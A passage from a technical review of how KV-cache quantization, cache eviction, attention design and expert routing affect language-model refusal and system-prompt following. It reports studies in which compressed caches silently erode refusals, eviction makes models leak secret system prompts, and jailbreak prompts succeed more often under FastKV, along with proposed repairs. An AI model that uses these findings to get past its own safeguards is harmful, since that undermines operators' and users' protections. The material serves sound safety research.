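An operator would probably notice most of the large losses in the table. When perplexity rises several hundredfold, as it did for Gemma at 2 bits and Qwen at 4, the model can no longer predict ordinary text and would fail almost any quality check. These results show that low precision can break a model, but not that refusal fails before other abilities.

Mistral-7B is the main example of a silent loss. With a 4-bit cache, it answered 50 requests that it had previously refused, while its perplexity barely changed. Its total refusals fell only from 328 to 322, so it must also have refused about 44 requests that it had previously answered. Its choice to answer or refuse changed on about 18% of requests, compared with about 4% with an 8-bit cache. The refusal rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, which chance could explain.

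Yi-1.5-9B shows a small but clearer shift. At 4 bits its perplexity also rose by only 3%, but it stopped refusing 26 prompts and began refusing about 8 others, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. On HarmBench, though, it refused slightly more often with the 4-bit cache than with the uncompressed one. At 3 bits its refusal rate on AdvBench fell by 17 percentage points and its perplexity rose by 26%. A careful operator would notice the rise in perplexity but might accept it to save memory.

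Perplexity can also rise sharply without a drop in refusals of harmful requests. At 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity was nearly five times the original's, but the model refused slightly more harmful requests. It also refused 30.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 7.6%.

Few results compare refusal with another specific ability, but those for Qwen2.5-7B do. With an 8-bit cache, the model lost almost no refusals and its perplexity rose by 6%, but the share of IFEval prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 69.5% to 59.9%. It failed nearly a quarter of the prompts it had passed before compression. In this model, refusal held up better than instruction-following. Perplexity predicted neither change well, so the result is stronger evidence for testing behaviour directly than for the idea that alignment is especially fragile.

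Refusal rates for broken models need some caution, because judges can mistake garbled text for refusal. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen appeared to refuse 97.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts but only 10.0% of AdvBench's harmful ones. Xu and colleagues take such results as a sign that a model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but that alone would not make it refuse harmless requests far more often. Garbled text counted as refusal may explain part of the difference. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, Xu and colleagues found 16 prompts where rounding only the keys produced fluent harmful replies, averaging 1,137 characters. Rounding the values as well shortened these replies to an average of 76 characters of mostly incoherent text, which the judge counted as refusals.

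### Eight-bit formats and speculative decoding

Xu and colleagues describe cache quantization as a default in model-serving software such as vLLM. They tested two of vLLM's 8-bit floating-point formats on Qwen2.5-7B. A floating-point format uses some bits for a number's rough size and others for its exact value. One of the two formats, e5m2, has two bits for the exact value, so between 4 and 8 it can store only 4, 5, 6 and 7. The other, e4m3, has three, so it can store numbers half a unit apart in that range.

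Of 100 AdvBench requests, Qwen2.5-7B refused 99 with a 16-bit cache, 93 with the 8-bit floating-point format e4m3 and 69 with another, e5m2. Of the 99 requests it refused with the 16-bit cache, it no longer refused 7.1% with e4m3 (95% interval 3.5 to 13.9) and 30.3% with e5m2 (22.1 to 40.0). With evenly spaced 8-bit levels, it had lost only 0.2% of its refusals on the full set, so "8-bit cache" is too vague a description for judging a service's safety. Cache rounding also affected Qwen2.5-7B more than the other models tested, so they may lose much less in these formats. Xu and colleagues do not report perplexity for these runs, so it is unclear whether an ordinary quality check would have caught the problem.

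Operators also monitor how efficiently a system runs, but those measurements can look normal when refusal has failed. Many systems use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Xu and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-7B with a draft model of half a billion weights and quantized only the large model's cache. At 4 bits, the large model's refusal rate on a set of plainly harmful requests fell from 63.2% to zero. The share of draft tokens it accepted fell from 38.8% to 23.5%, and the system slowed from 25.3 to 17.0 tokens a second.

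An alert operator might have investigated that slowdown. But the refusal rate was also zero at 3 bits, where the speed was almost back to normal and the large model accepted 43.4% of the draft tokens, more than it had with the original cache. A high acceptance rate only means that the two models agree on the next token, not that either would refuse a dangerous request.

### How outliers can erase the signal for refusal

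Xu and colleagues estimate that, because the signals behind refusal are weak, refusal is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than the model's activity as a whole. However, they assumed how weak these signals are and did not measure it.

They also offer a more specific explanation, which they tested. Each position in a key or value vector is a channel, and a few channels take much larger values than the rest. If all the channels share one set of levels, these outliers widen the steps for all of them, as one large weight does for its group. Let $R_c$ be the range of channel $c$, meaning its largest value minus its smallest, and let $R$ be the largest range of any channel. With $b$ bits there are $2^b - 1$ steps between levels, so the step size is

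$$\Delta = \frac{R}{2^b - 1}$$

If a value is equally likely to fall anywhere between two levels, the rounding error is spread evenly from $-\Delta/2$ to $\Delta/2$, and its average square is $\Delta^2/12$. Giving each channel its own levels replaces $R$ with $R_c$. For the set $S$ of channels that carry refusal, the average squared errors are therefore

$$\text{shared levels: } \frac{R^2}{12(2^b-1)^2}, \qquad \text{own levels: } \frac{\overline{R_S^2}}{12(2^b-1)^2}$$

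where $\overline{R_S^2}$ is the average of $R_c^2$ over those channels. Dividing the second by the first cancels the number of bits, and the share of the error that separate levels remove is

$$1 - \frac{\overline{R_S^2}}{R^2}$$

Suppose an outlier channel has a range of 100, a refusal channel has a range of 1, and the cache uses 4 bits. If the channels share the same levels, the 15 steps between levels are each 6.67 wide. Refusal values between −0.5 and 0.5 then all round to zero, and the cache loses the channel's information about refusing. Giving the refusal channel its own levels, 0.067 apart, preserves that information. By the formula, separate levels remove $1 - 1/10{,}000$, or 99.99%, of the error.

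The formula overstates the error in this example because it assumes that a channel's values spread over many steps, and here they all fall within one. If every value between −0.5 and 0.5 becomes zero, the average squared error is 0.083, not 3.7. Separate levels reduce it to 0.00037, which removes 99.6% of the error, so the conclusion is the same. If the refusal channel instead had a range of 90, almost as large as the outlier's, separate levels would remove only 19% of the error.

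When Xu and colleagues rounded only Qwen2.5-7B's keys to 4 bits, the model lost 92.2% of its refusals, compared with 0.6% when they rounded only the values. This may be because attention averages the values but uses the match between a query and a key as an exponent. An error of 1 in that match multiplies the token's share of attention by about 2.7 before the shares are rescaled to add up to 1.

### Three failure modes and their repairs

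The formula describes rounding error, and Xu and colleagues needed a test that measures refusal. They first round one layer at a time to 3 bits to find the layer where this costs the most refusals. They then repeat the test on that layer with separate levels for each channel and compute what they call per-channel reduction:

$$\mathrm{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{refusals lost with separate levels}}{\text{refusals lost with shared levels}}$$

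Qwen2.5-7B's most sensitive layer is its first. Rounding it eliminated 68.8% of refusals with shared levels and 31.2% with separate ones. Separate levels therefore prevented about 55% of the loss, a share called the PCR. The researchers also count the layers where rounding that layer alone eliminates more than 20% of refusals. They use the PCR and this count to infer which of three failure modes is likely.

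| Failure mode | PCR | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers drown out the refusal channels | Above 70%, at most three sensitive layers | Separate levels for each group of 64 channels |
| The refusal channels are themselves outliers | Below 30% | 16-bit storage for the most sensitive layers |
| Refusal depends on many layers | Above 70%, four or more sensitive layers | 16-bit storage for the top three or four layers, groups of 64 elsewhere |

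When the PCR is between 30% and 70%, the procedure uses a mixture of 16-bit layers and groups of 64. It takes about 35 minutes in total on one graphics chip and needs no retraining.

Some of the repairs restored most of the lost refusals. Quantizing in groups of 64 reduced Gemma-2-9B's loss of refusals at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%. Grouping barely helped Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits, but storing the cache for its first two layers in 16 bits cut the loss from 90.3% to 1.9% and took 7% more cache memory. Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest model, needed much more memory to repair. Reducing its loss at 3 bits from 43.8% to 6.9% required keeping 15 of its 32 layers in 16 bits, which added 47% to the cache memory. Protecting more layers did not always help. Qwen lost 0.6% of its refusals with three layers in 16 bits and 5.8% with four.

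The evidence that PCR identifies the right repair is weaker. None of the eleven models had a PCR below 30%, so the pure case, in which the refusal channels are the outliers, is untested. Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini all scored between 50% and 56%, but the researchers used groups of 64 for Yi and kept two layers at 16 bits for Qwen and fifteen for Phi. Qwen's PCR also depends on the prompts. On AdvBench it was 74%, with only two sensitive layers. The table prescribes groups of 64 for that result, but that repair left Qwen with a loss of 88.2%. Gemma's perfect score is based on only three lost refusals.

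Xu and colleagues chose the cutoffs using the same models they report on, but they also tested one model from outside the study, OLMo-2-7B. The recommended groups of 64 cut its loss from 64.3% to 1.8%. An operator could reasonably try both repairs and measure refusal after each, rather than rely on the score to choose between them.

The quantization method can matter as much as the number of bits. KIVI, an existing method that gives each key channel its own quantization levels, reduced Llama-3.1-8B's loss at 2 bits from 58.1% to 17.6%. Another method rotates the vectors before rounding to spread large values over many channels. At 2 bits, it eliminated Gemma's losses but raised Qwen's from 80.2% to 92.4%.

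Refusal depends mainly on the first layer in Qwen2.5-7B and on about a dozen layers in Mistral-7B. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou attribute such differences to post-training, not architecture. That would fit the view that training sets behaviour, but their eleven models differ in both post-training and architecture. A better test would give one pre-trained model several kinds of post-training and compare which layers refusal depends on in each version. No one has yet repeated Kaya's experiment with reversed and shuffled weight errors using cache errors instead, which could show whether the size or the pattern of the cache error determines which refusals fail.

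### Instructions that disappear with discarded entries

Another way to save memory is to discard entries, and the effects depend on which tokens the software keeps. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) compared five discarding policies on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and the most recent ones. H2O keeps tokens that receive a lot of attention from later tokens, while SnapKV counts only attention from the last few tokens and TOVA only attention from the last one. K-Norm discards the keys with the largest magnitude, which tend to attract the least attention, without measuring attention itself.

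The researchers compressed the cache for the prompt before the model began to reply. Operators benefit from doing this with a system prompt, the standing instructions they place before every conversation. Because the text is the same each time, the software can compress the prompt's cache once and reuse it for every user.

When a prompt contained several instructions, compression reduced compliance with some faster than with others. With light compression, Llama3 almost always followed an instruction to reply in a particular language, but its compliance fell quickly as StreamingLLM discarded more of the prompt. Compliance with other kinds of instruction fell more slowly. An average score across all the instructions would show only a gradual decline.

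Chen and colleagues then tested whether models keep a system prompt secret. Each system prompt contained a directive, such as a formatting rule, and a defence, which told the model not to disclose its instructions. They asked each model to repeat all its previous instructions and measured how much of the directive's wording appeared in the reply.

When the defence was placed first, models leaked little under light compression. Leakage rose sharply as compression increased, most clearly with StreamingLLM, then fell again under very heavy compression. It peaks at moderate compression because the model has lost the instruction to keep the text secret but still has enough of the text to repeat it. Models kept following the directive well throughout most of this range, so an operator who checked only whether the assistant did its job would have found little wrong.

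With the order reversed, so that the directive came first and the defence last, the models' ability to follow the directive declined quickly instead. The main reason is that several of the policies favour recent text. Suppose a system prompt in the original order has an 80-token defence followed by a 40-token directive, and the software may keep half of the 120 entries. StreamingLLM keeps the first 4 and the last 56, which cover the whole directive but only 20 of the defence's 80 tokens.

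TOVA does not fit this pattern. It tended to keep more of the defence in either order, and the researchers speculate that this may be because commands attract more attention.

Their remedy, fair eviction, gives each instruction a share of the cache in proportion to its length. If the software can keep $b$ of $n$ entries, an instruction of $n_X$ tokens gets

$$b_X = b\,\frac{n_X}{n}$$

In the example, the defence keeps 40 entries and the directive 20. The original policy then chooses which tokens to keep within each part.

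Chen and colleagues measured the benefit by averaging the gain in following the directive and the reduction in leakage, each on a scale from 0 to 1. When the software discarded 40% to 70% of the entries, fair eviction improved StreamingLLM's score by 0.22 on Llama3 and 0.18 on Qwen2.5. The gains for H2O were only 0.01 and 0.02, about the same as their variation across compression levels.

Software that deletes equal shares of both parts may still delete the wrong words. K-Norm already discarded the two parts at nearly equal rates, yet the models followed directives poorly and leaked a lot. Chen and colleagues therefore tried protecting the central phrase of the defence from deletion. On Qwen2.5 this improved H2O's score by 0.11, far more than fair eviction had. But someone has to choose the phrase, and fair eviction requires knowing where each instruction begins and ends. Both are practical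 for a fixed system prompt but much harder for a conversation that grows as the model runs, a case the researchers did not test.

### Why this matters for a character defined in a system prompt

Cache compression can't alter the part of a model's character that is in its weights. But operators often add to that character through the system prompt, which may set a name, a tone, or limits on what the assistant will discuss. While the model writes its reply, it can access those instructions only through the cache.

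Suppose a tutoring service tells a model to be patient and encouraging, and never to give a pupil the answer to an exercise. If the software discards most of the second instruction, the tutor will still sound patient and encouraging but will start giving out answers. Because the service compresses the system prompt once and reuses it, the same loss would affect every conversation. Rounding errors in the weights, by contrast, mostly change scattered replies.

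No experiment has yet shown this with a personality. Chen and colleagues tested formatting rules, language and secrecy. A trait such as patience might survive compression better because the model's earlier replies also display it. A prohibition lacks this support because it may not affect any reply until someone asks for the forbidden thing. To test for this problem, an operator would have to check each instruction in the system prompt separately, using the same compression as the service.

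Storing the cache less precisely can also weaken a system prompt. Xu and colleagues added a system prompt that told models to refuse harmful requests, then quantized the cache that held it. At 4 bits the prompt worked well, reducing Mistral-7B's loss of refusals from 15.2% to 0.6%. At 2 bits it still helped five of the nine models tested, but the other four lost more refusals with the prompt than without it. Llama-3.1-8B's loss rose from 58.1% to 74.4%. Xu and colleagues suggest that in such models the prompt only added more damaged entries to the cache.

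### Discarded entries and attacks on refusal

Deleting part of a user's message can change whether the model recognises it as harmful. In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao (2026) studied this in Llama-3.1-8B with FastKV, which processes every token in the earlier layers but passes only some to the later ones (a quarter in this study). They attacked the model with prompts from AdvPrompter, a program that rewrites harmful requests to get around refusals.

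Compression made the attacks more successful. When the researchers prepared the prompts using Llama-3.1-8B itself, the success rate rose from 44.0% to 50.6%, averaged over ten runs. With prompts prepared using a different model, it rose from 29.9% to 63.2%. Ni and Lao argue that the disguise around a harmful request draws the model's attention away from the request, so FastKV discards the words that would have triggered a refusal.

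Their method, AnchorKV, changes which tokens FastKV keeps. They averaged the keys in one layer over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and took the difference as a direction that indicates harm. Each token then gets the score

$$\text{score}_t = a_t - \lambda\,\bar{a}\,h_t$$

where $a_t$ is FastKV's measure of the token's importance, $\bar{a}$ is its average, and $h_t$ is how far the token's key lies in the harmful direction beyond a threshold. FastKV then keeps the tokens with the highest scores. Setting the strength $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary FastKV. The method never penalises the first four tokens or the most important 30%, so that it doesn't delete the core of the prompt.

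At a penalty strength of 10, the attacks' success rate fell from 68% to 13%, while the average score on LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts, fell only from 47.6 to 46.6. But at a strength of 300, the success rate was 78%, higher than with no penalty, apparently because so little of the original prompt was left.

It is not clear why the method works. If refusals fail because the software discards words that reveal harm, a penalty on harmful-looking tokens should make the problem worse, because the software would discard more of them. Some of the improvement could consist of stock refusals unrelated to the request, which Ni and Lao observed under heavy compression. They identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I apologize", which may not separate these replies from refusals prompted by harmful content. Testing harmless requests that sound dangerous would help settle this,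 but they did not do so. They also tested only one target model, and used AdvBench both to find the harmful direction and to measure the attacks.

Other results suggest that discarding entries does not always help an attacker. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested cache compression on four families of models with several kinds of attack in *When Efficiency Meets Safety*. Compression made some attacks fail and others more successful, and methods that merge entries were riskier. A model's resistance to one attack under one compression method is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond if either the attack or the method changes.

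## Attention designs that share or compress keys and values from the start

Unlike cache compression, grouped-query attention and similar designs are part of the model from the start of training, so the model learns everything, including when to refuse, with a limited set of keys and values. This section is about whether such a model behaves differently from one trained without that limit.

### What each design stores

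In ordinary multi-head attention, each head $i$ has its own weights for turning a token's internal vector $x_t$ into a key and a value:

$$k_t^{(i)} = W_K^{(i)} x_t, \qquad v_t^{(i)} = W_V^{(i)} x_t$$

The cache holds both for every head. In grouped-query attention there are $h$ query heads but only $g$ sets of keys and values, and head $i$ uses set $G(i) = \lceil i g / h \rceil$. Its output is

$$o_t^{(i)} = \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}^{(i)}\, v_j^{(G(i))}, \qquad a_{t,j}^{(i)} \propto e^{\,q_t^{(i)} \cdot k_j^{(G(i))}/\sqrt{d}}$$

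where $d$ is the length of each key. With 32 heads and 8 sets, heads 1 to 4 share the first set. They still have different queries, so they can attend to different tokens, but they match those queries against the same keys. Setting $g = h$ gives multi-head attention again, and $g = 1$ gives multi-query attention, where all heads share one set.

For multi-head latent attention, the stored vector $c_t$ and the keys and values that come from it are

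$$c_t = W_{\text{down}}\, x_t, \qquad k_t^{(i)} = W_{UK}^{(i)} c_t, \qquad v_t^{(i)} = W_{UV}^{(i)} c_t$$

The software never has to compute the full keys. Since $q \cdot (W_{UK}\, c) = (W_{UK}^{\top} q) \cdot c$, it can transform the query once and compare it directly with the stored latent vectors. This shortcut fails if the model rotates each key to mark the token's position, so a small extra key, shared by all heads, carries the position. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a configuration from DeepSeek-V3 in which the latent vector has 512 values and the position key has 64, for a total of 576.

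The table gives the cache size for a model with 32 layers, 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit values. In the first three designs, each layer stores $2 g d$ values per token. A KiB is 1,024 bytes.

| Design | Values per token and layer | Cache per token | Cache for 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head, 32 sets | 8,192 | 512 KiB | 16 GiB |
| Grouped-query, 8 sets | 2,048 | 128 KiB | 4 GiB |
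| Multi-query, 1 set | 256 | 16 KiB | 0.5 GiB |
| Latent | 576 | 36 KiB | 1.1 GiB |

Latent attention loses some of its advantage when a model is split across several chips. Grouped-query attention can divide its shared sets of keys and values among the chips, but in latent attention every head uses the whole latent vector, so every chip has to load it. With 8 shared sets on 8 chips, each chip loads 256 numbers per token per layer, compared with 576 for latent attention.

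Liu and colleagues also ran one of the few controlled comparisons of these designs. They trained eleven versions of a 2.9-billion-weight model on the same 98 billion tokens, adjusting other parts of the network to keep the number of weights equal. Average perplexity was 13.86 with multi-head attention, 14.14 with grouped-query, 14.31 with multi-query and 13.73 with latent attention. Accuracy on common-sense questions ranged only from 57.6% to 58.8% across these four. The models had no post-training, so the comparison can't show whether the choice of attention design affects refusals.

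### Sharing across layers and fixed-size memory

Another way to shrink the cache is to let several layers use the same keys and values, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash does. If each pair of layers shares one set, the cache halves. Meng, Yao and Zhang (2025) warn in *TransMLA* that this can hurt performance when the layers would otherwise attend to different things.

Hybrid models go further and replace some attention layers with a memory whose size never grows. One such layer, Gated DeltaNet, keeps a single matrix $S$ and updates it with every token. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use the form

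$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - 2\beta_t\, k_t k_t^{\top}) + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t\, q_t$$

The last term of the update writes the new value into the matrix under its key. The bracket changes what the matrix already held under that key, and $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks everything stored earlier. After 32,768 tokens, this memory takes about 1 MiB per layer, while the cache for a multi-head layer of the size in the table takes 512 MiB.

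Most hybrids keep ordinary attention in some layers, such as every fourth layer in Olmo Hybrid. IBM's small Granite 4.0 hybrid has 4 attention layers and 36 Mamba layers, so its cache grows by 8 KiB per token, compared with 80 KiB for a sister model with 40 attention layers. IBM says the hybrid design cuts total memory use by over 70% for long inputs and several simultaneous conversations.

### How attention design could affect behaviour

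The most obvious worry is that the model will lose early instructions, such as the system prompt, because a fixed-size memory must also store everything that follows. If $\alpha_t$ averaged 0.999, a value from the first token would keep 37% of its strength after 1,000 tokens and less than 1% after 5,000. However, the network computes $\alpha_t$ afresh for each token and can learn to keep it close to 1 to preserve important information.

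Tests of recall partly support this worry. In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026) hid a seven-digit number at different depths in long texts and asked 1-billion-weight models to retrieve it. Pure Mamba models often failed when the number was far back, as did models in which most layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. Hybrids of Mamba and full attention still found it in texts up to about 1.5 times as long as their training texts, where the ordinary transformer failed almost completely. Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 on a test of recall at 64,000 tokens, against 70.9 for the comparable transformer, when both used the same method to handle longer texts. At 4,000 tokens it scored slightly lower than the transformer, 92.8 against 95.8.

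So released hybrids may retrieve early text at least as well as transformers do. But retrieving a number on request is easier than following a prohibition last mentioned 50 pages earlier. Any claim that a hybrid would stop following such a rule earlier or later than a transformer would is still a hypothesis.

A second hypothesis is that sharing keys leaves less room for specialised heads. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that disabling a small set of heads could undermine a chat model's safety, and that extra training could spread the safety behaviour over more heads. If a few heads detect harmful requests, making them share keys with heads that do other work might make detection less reliable. But the network could adapt during training, for instance by placing those heads in the same group.

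Other evidence suggests attention may matter less. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights between aligned models and their base models, and located refusal mainly in the middle of the network and in the feed-forward parts of its layers, which process each token separately. Grouped-query and latent attention leave the feed-forward parts unchanged. But those parts can only work with information that attention has already gathered, so changing attention could still affect refusal.

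Fixed-size memory may also be more sensitive to rounding than an ordinary cache, which stores each key once, because Gated DeltaNet repeatedly updates a matrix that it has already rounded. Merrill and colleagues found that a common software optimisation sharply lowered Olmo Hybrid's scores after post-training. Storing the memory in 32-bit numbers brought the scores back to a similar level, which suggests that accumulated rounding was part of the problem. Nobody appears to have tested whether refusal gets worse in the same way.

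### What comparisons of released models can show

Li and colleagues made the broadest comparison of safety across designs, testing 32 open models from 13 families, ranging in size from 3 to 235 billion weights. They averaged results on five sets of harmful prompts, taking each model's worst result across several attack settings, so their ranking measures resistance to attack more than everyday refusal. The safest families were OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3. The most vulnerable were Seed-OSS, Mistral's older v0.3 and the models DeepSeek distilled from R1 by training them on R1's written reasoning.

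Model size had no consistent effect on safety. Larger Gemma models were safer, but larger models in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and R1-distilled families tended to be less safe.

Qwen3-Next shows why it is hard to draw conclusions about attention from such a ranking. This hybrid, which uses Gated DeltaNet, was much safer than the earlier Qwen3. The new attention design may not explain the improvement, because Alibaba's July 2025 update of Qwen3-30B also became much safer while keeping ordinary grouped-query attention. Li and colleagues suggest that the developer had put more effort into safety. Qwen3-Next also comes in two versions with the same base model, one trained to reason at length before answering and one to answer directly. The reasoning version is among the three safest models in the study, while several ordinary dense models are safer than the direct-answer version.

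The same weights can behave differently depending on whether the model thinks before answering. Four models that can run either way gave unsafe responses to 9.3% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench when they answered at once, and to 16.3% when they thought first. Most of the increase came from harmful content in the reasoning, which the researchers also counted. When they counted only final answers, the rate with thinking was 10.8%. Thinking did help against the strongest attacks.

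Distillation had some of the largest effects, though it left the attention design unchanged. The R1-distilled models were consistently less safe than the models they started from. One type of attack, which adds text to the end of the prompt, succeeded against Llama-3.1-70B on AdvBench 7.9% of the time before distillation and 58.6% after.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 121 models, also concludes that post-training is the primary determinant of where a model falls between safety and usefulness. Within families that share a post-training recipe, the overall score rose steeply with size up to about 4 billion weights and then levelled off. Qwen3.5 went from 59.0 at 0.8 billion to 73.4 at 4 billion, but gained only 3 more points by 27 billion. Different distillation methods produced very different models from the same base, and in one case the score for adversarial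 robustness fell from 56.9 to 2.6. That score measures whether small changes to a question's wording mislead the model, not how often it refuses.

These comparisons show that post-training has a large effect. Neither study varied attention design while holding the data and safety training fixed, so the effect of attention design could also be large.

A clearer estimate of the effect of post-training comes from Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve versions from different points in its training, all with the same architecture. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench prompts, compared with 3.9% for the final instruction-following version and 7.6% for the final reasoning version. An earlier stage of the instruction-following version had a lower rate, 3.0%.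 Attention design would need a very large effect to match a drop of 35 points, though an effect of 3 or 4 points would still matter to an operator.

### Models converted from one design to another

When no otherwise identical model with a different attention design exists for comparison, researchers can make one by converting a finished model. Meng and colleagues prove that latent attention can reproduce any grouped-query model using a cache of the same size. The latent vector contains all the shared keys and values, and the matrices that rebuild each head's keys copy out the set that head uses. This conversion leaves the model's replies unchanged, so any change in behaviour must come from later training or further compression.

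The researchers converted Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights, then trained the converted and original versions on the same instruction data, adjusting only the weights for keys and values. The converted models fitted the data better and scored higher, especially in mathematics and coding. Nearly the same experiment could measure how conversion affects refusal, but these tests covered only accuracy.

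The proof also leaves out position information. According to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), the practical conversion is approximate because it squeezes this information into the first head. A later version of *TransMLA* used conversion to shrink the cache of LLaMA-2-7B by 93%, about the same as the reduction from 512 to 36 KiB in the table above. The model then needed training on 6 billion tokens to recover its benchmark scores.

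Zhou, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, reduce the initial damage. Earlier conversions kept the compressed weights $\hat{W}$ close to the original weights $W$. CARE runs sample inputs $X$ through the model and minimises the error in the layer's output instead,

$$\lVert XW - X\hat{W} \rVert^2$$

and it gives more of the cache to layers that are harder to compress. After a short period of further training, the converted models matched the originals' accuracy. The researchers used chat versions of Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, which do refuse harmful requests, but they measured perplexity, standard benchmarks and retrieval from long texts. Their formula also has the weakness that Wee and colleagues identified in quantization, since it gives refusal no special weight. And the repair training could itself change refusal, for better or worse, depending on whether its text contains any.

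### The nearest thing to twins

No published study appears to have tested calibration or sycophancy in a converted model, or in a pair of models with different attention designs and identical post-training. Two studies come close to testing refusal this way.

Merrill and colleagues built Olmo Hybrid to be as close as possible to Olmo 3 apart from its attention. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet and reused most of the post-training. The data for the last two stages were identical, and an earlier stage differed only in some added examples of tool use. After the last of these stages, the models' scores were:

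| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 69.3 | 57.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.5 | 10.1 |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 82.0 | 80.5 |
| AlpacaEval 3 (judged quality of chat replies) | 43.3 | 56.3 |

Nearly the same post-training had quite different results on the two models. That counts against the strong claim that only data matter, at least at this size and amount of training. But factors other than the attention layers could also have contributed, since the models were extended to long texts by different methods and the hybrid's scores depended on software settings. The team did not test safety. Running SORRY-Bench on Olmo Hybrid, with the same judge as in the Olmo 3 study, would be an easy first step.

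The other pair does have safety scores, which IBM published in its *granite-4.0-h-micro* model card. The card compares the small hybrid with an all-attention version, both with 3 billion weights. The hybrid scored 96.3 against 97.1 on SALAD-Bench and 84.4 against 86.1 on AttaQ, two sets of harmful requests on which higher scores are safer. It scored higher on IFEval, at 84.3 against 82.3. According to The Decoder, IBM trained the whole Granite 4.0 series on the same 22 trillion tokens. But the two models also differ in width, number of heads and how they mark positions, and the card gives no margins of error, so gaps of one or two points could come from the hybrid design, these other differences or chance. The scores still make a large loss of safety from this kind of hybrid unlikely. Both models use grouped-query attention in their attention layers, so comparing them doesn't show the effect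 of sharing keys.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

The eleven models that Liu and colleagues trained are a good starting point for studying how attention design affects behaviour, because they differ in attention but not in data, and their weights are public. Researchers could give each model the same post-training, then measure refusal, over-refusal, calibration and sycophancy. The models are small and had little pre-training, so they would make poor assistants, but they could still learn to decline requests.

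The post-training would need several runs per design, with the examples in a different random order each time. Two runs of the same design will not refuse at exactly the same rate, and a difference between designs means little unless it exceeds that variation. If the refusal rate typically varied by $\sigma$ between runs, then with $n$ runs per design the smallest difference that a study would detect 80% of the time is roughly

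$$\delta \approx 2.8\,\sigma \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With $\sigma$ at 2 percentage points and five runs, that is about 3.5 points. Repeating the pre-training as well would be better, since each design currently has only one pre-trained model, but it would be far more expensive.

Researchers could extend the test to larger models by converting a chat model to latent attention, training it until its benchmark scores recover, and giving an unconverted copy the same training. Comparing the two would separate the effect of the new design from that of the extra text. Both experiments should include long conversations in which a rule appears only in the system prompt, because a smaller or fixed-size memory seems most likely to affect how models follow early instructions.

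## Mixture-of-experts models and the part routing plays in behaviour

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network in some layers with several expert networks, and a router chooses which experts process each token. *Localizing Safety Alignment* found much of a model's refusal behaviour in the feed-forward networks. If refusal depends on particular experts, it could fail whenever the router picks others, a risk that ordinary models don't have.

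### How routing works

A dense model runs its whole feed-forward network for every token. A mixture-of-experts model, also called a sparse model, has $E$ smaller networks in its place and runs only $k$ of them. The router multiplies the token's internal vector $x$ by a small matrix $W_r$ to get one score per expert, then converts the scores into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1. The layer runs the set $T$ of the $k$ experts with the highest shares and adds up their outputs. Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, write this in a form that amounts to

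$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_r x), \qquad y = f_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i \in T} w_i\, f_i(x)$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. The first term comes from shared experts, which some models run for every token whatever the router chooses. The weight $w_i$ is simply $p_i$ in some models. Others rescale the chosen shares so that they add up to 1 again.

| Model | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | Shared experts |
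|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 |

During training, a router can fall into the habit of sending most tokens to a few experts, which then learn the most and attract even more tokens. Developers usually discourage this with a load-balancing penalty. A common form is

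$$L = E \sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i\, P_i$$

where $f_i$ is now the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is its average share. With four experts and one choice per token, the penalty is 1 if the tokens spread evenly and 4 if they all go to one expert. The penalty may also make it less likely that a single expert ends up handling all refusals.

Suppose a layer's router scores four experts at 2.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.1 and picks the top two, with rescaled weights of 0.69 and 0.31. For simplicity, let the four experts' outputs be single numbers: 1, 3, −3 and 0. The layer's output is 0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × 3 = 1.62. If a small disturbance raises the third score from 1.1 to 1.3, the third expert replaces the second, the weights become 0.67 and 0.33, and the output falls to −0.33. In a dense layer, a disturbance this small would normally change the output only slightly.

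The jump tends to be smaller in real models. When a layer uses eight experts, one that is only narrowly selected usually has a small weight, and shared experts contribute the same output whichever others are selected. But a model chooses experts in dozens of layers for every token, so rounding error or a change in batch size could plausibly alter some of the choices.

### Whether sparse models behave differently from dense ones

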